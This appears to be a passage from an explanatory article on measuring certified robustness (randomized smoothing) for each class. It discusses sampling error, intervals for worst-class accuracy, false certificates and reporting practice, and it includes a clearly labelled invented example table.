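Researchers often use the bootstrap to put an interval around such a measure, repeating the calculation on random resamples of the test data. Resampling adds sampling error to the error already in the scores. In simulations with 100 equally accurate groups of 50 people, Lum and colleagues found that the usual 95% bootstrap intervals for the variance never contained the true value of zero. After they subtracted both errors, the intervals contained the true value 99.7% of the time, and about 95% of the time when the groups' true accuracies differed.

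Demographic labels may be wrong, which adds another source of error. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) simulated false negative rates and found that sampling error usually mattered more than bias from noisy group labels, especially for small groups. A larger sample reduces only the sampling error, so label quality becomes the main concern in large datasets. Leaving out small groups is not a solution because, as Lum and colleagues point out, it excludes people who may already be marginalized.

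ImageNet is much harder to measure by class than CIFAR-10, and a sample of 500 images cannot cover its 1,000 classes. The full validation set has 50 images per class, and certifying it at the speed Cohen and colleagues reported would take one graphics card 64 days. Even then, if every class had a true score of 50%, the lowest measured score would be about 27% on average, from sampling error alone.

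An evaluation can cover more images if it uses fewer noisy copies of each. With 1,000 copies instead of 100,000, the full validation set would take about 15 hours. The largest possible radius would drop from 3.8σ to 2.5σ, and a radius of 0.5 at σ = 0.5 would require about 88% of the votes instead of 84.5%. Images with vote shares between those two values would no longer be certified at that radius, and some classes may have more of these images than others. The extra coverage is probably worth this loss when the goal is to find weak classes. Merging the 1,000 classes into a few dozen broader groups would also help, but it would average weak classes with the others in their group.

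### Errors in the certificates

The failure rate α of a certificate, usually 0.001, covers the chance that the random noise leads to a false certificate for an image. It doesn't measure how well the test images represent other images.

Cohen and colleagues give a bound for the effect of false certificates on a test score. If Y of m test images pass, then with probability at least 1 − ρ over the random noise, the share that truly meets the requirement is at least

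(1/(1 − α)) · ( Y/m − α − √(2α(1 − α) ln(1/ρ)/m) − ln(1/ρ)/(3m) ).

If half of 500 images pass and α and ρ are both 0.001, the bound is 49.0%, a correction of one point. Cohen and colleagues plotted the correction for ImageNet and found it negligible. Sampling error for the same 500 images gives a 95% interval of about 46% to 54%.

For a class of 50 images, the formula is needlessly conservative, and it is better to count false certificates directly. The chance of at least one is below 5%, and the chance of two or more is about 0.1%. False certificates are therefore unlikely to change the class score by more than 2 points, while the score's standard error is 7 points. Lowering α or drawing more noisy copies makes each certificate more reliable, but only more test images reduce the standard error.

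Scores also vary between training runs. Over three runs with the recipe for easy images at σ = 0.5, overall accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.2 points. In Mohapatra and colleagues' experiments at the same σ, the standard deviation for the worst class was 4.8 points. The networks differed in other ways, but a stable average does not guarantee stable class scores. A claim about a training method, rather than one trained network, needs several runs.

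### A report by class

A sound report starts with a certified accuracy curve for each class, from the full test set where possible. At each radius it should also give an interval and enough detail to show why images failed. The following invented results are for three of ten classes, with 1,000 test images each, at σ = 0.5. All figures are percentages:

| Class | Correct without smoothing | Correct with smoothing | Wrong with smoothing | Abstained | Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 | Interval |
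|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship | 96 | 80 | 12 | 8 | 60 | 56 to 64 |
| Deer | 93 | 50 | 15 | 35 | 25 | 21 to 29 |
| Cat | 80 | 42 | 33 | 25 | 16 | 13 to 20 |

The column without smoothing shows how large the gaps were before smoothing. Ships lead cats by 16 points without smoothing and by 38 with it, but the odds ratio between them hardly changes, from 6 to 5.5. Ships lead deer by 3 points without smoothing and by 30 with it, and the odds ratio more than doubles, from 1.8 to 4. Cats have the lowest score, but deer lost more to smoothing than ships did by both measures. Adding a column for the noise-trained network without the vote would separate the effect of training from that of voting.

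Most of the failures on deer images are abstentions, and a procedure that bounds the runner-up class's votes separately might certify some of these images. More than half of the failures on cat images are wrong answers, which no change in the certificate can correct.

Certified accuracy counts both abstentions and wrong labels as failures, but the difference can matter in use. In network intrusion detection, the application in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, a system could pass an abstention to a human analyst, while an attack it labels harmless would go through. Attackers can also exploit abstentions. Cohen and colleagues note that a change slightly smaller than the true robust radius can leave the vote almost tied, so that their faster prediction procedure abstains at a high rate. Classes with narrow majorities are the easiest to attack this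 way.

The figures in a report also need a common denominator. The intrusion detection paper measures resistance to actual attacks only on correctly classified samples, but certified accuracy on all samples. Resistance was up to 30 points higher than certified accuracy. The paper attributes this gap to a cautious confidence bound based on 200 noisy copies, but the different denominators would also produce a gap. If one class has more misclassified images than another, excluding them from one measure could change the ranking of the classes.

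The intervals in the table account for choosing the worst class after seeing the scores. Ordinary 95% intervals are too narrow for this, because any of the ten could miss its class's true value. The simplest correction gives each class a 99.5% interval, so that the probability that all ten contain their true values is at least 95%. The lowest of the ten lower limits and the lowest of the ten upper limits then form a valid interval for the true worst-class accuracy, even if the lowest-scoring class is not truly the worst. For Jin and colleagues' worst class, with seven certified images out of 50, the ordinary interval is 6% to 27% and the corrected one is 4% to 33%.

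Alternatively, evaluators can use half of the test set to choose the class and the other half to measure it. This gives an unbiased score for the chosen class but halves the sample, and the choice may be wrong.

A comparison of two methods on the same images should include how many images each method certified that the other did not. For example, Jin and colleagues' regularizer raised the worst class's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 32% to 42% at σ = 0.25 and a radius of 0.25, a net gain of five images out of 50. If the same class was worst both times, this could mean five images gained and none lost, or eight gained and three lost. If neither method were better, a difference at least this large would arise about 6% of the time in the first case and 23% in the second. Publishing the true label, predicted label and certified radius of every test image would let readers make these calculations.

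### What recent papers and evaluators provide

*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* surveyed 13 papers on general smoothing methods from leading conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten of them developed their own model and claimed the best results so far. Seven of those ten based the claim on the average certified radius alone and did not achieve better certified accuracy at every radius. The survey did not record whether any paper gave results by class.

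Jin and colleagues are an exception among later papers because they report overall and worst-class figures side by side. Their tables give no intervals. They also do not name the worst class, so readers cannot tell whether the same class is worst across radii and methods.

The newest certificates may guarantee robustness only on average. The test in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* certifies an image with a single run of the network. In the paper's main ImageNet comparison, which gives only overall figures, the test certified 56% of the images at σ = 0.5 and a radius of 0.14, compared with 70% for randomized smoothing. Its rate of false approvals was 2.3%, within the chosen limit of 5%. That limit applies to the average over future inputs, and the paper states that it is not guaranteed for any particular class or subpopulation. With ten classes of equal size, a rate of 50% in one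 class and zero in the others would satisfy it.

In ordinary smoothing, each image's certificate is valid regardless of its class, and researchers average across images only when they summarize the results. If the new test uses a single threshold for all classes, it gives no guarantee for any one class.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that practitioners lack clear criteria for judging certification methods, and that words like "guaranteed" can lead users to expect more security than a certificate provides. They stress that a certificate does not show whether a prediction is correct or whether someone has already altered the input. Their example is a useless classifier that certifies every input because it always returns the same class with 75% of the votes.

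Certified accuracy avoids this problem in research because the true labels of test images are known. Users see only the predicted class and the radius, so it would help to report what share of the certified answers for each predicted class are correct. If the system often certifies cats as dogs, this share would be low for "dog", although certified accuracy for true dogs could be high. Cullen and colleagues consider a missing certificate the only reliable signal that the method currently offers. If operators review every uncertified image, classes with few certificates will also face more delays and false alarms.

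### The case for a single headline number

Developers often have to choose among many models. Lum and colleagues criticize the usual summary measures but still argue that summaries are necessary, because nobody can compare bar charts for hundreds or thousands of models. A fixed headline number also prevents authors from looking at the results and then choosing the class, radius and noise level that favor their method.

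The overall figure is also the most precise. Suppose one method is truly 4 points better than another, and researchers test each on its own sample of 500 images. If the true overall certified accuracies are 64% and 60%, sampling error will reverse the order about 10% of the time. If researchers instead compare the methods on one class, with 50 images per sample and true accuracies of 24% and 20%, the order will reverse about 30% of the time. Rankings by worst-class accuracy on such small samples would therefore often be due to chance.

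These are good reasons to report a headline number, but not to choose the average certified radius. Overall certified accuracy at a radius fixed in advance is just as easy to compare, and increasing the noise does not raise it for a constant classifier. The precision argument also weakens with larger samples. With 1,000 images per class, as in CIFAR-10's full test set, the chance of reversing the order falls to about 2%, which is low enough to report worst-class accuracy alongside the overall figure.
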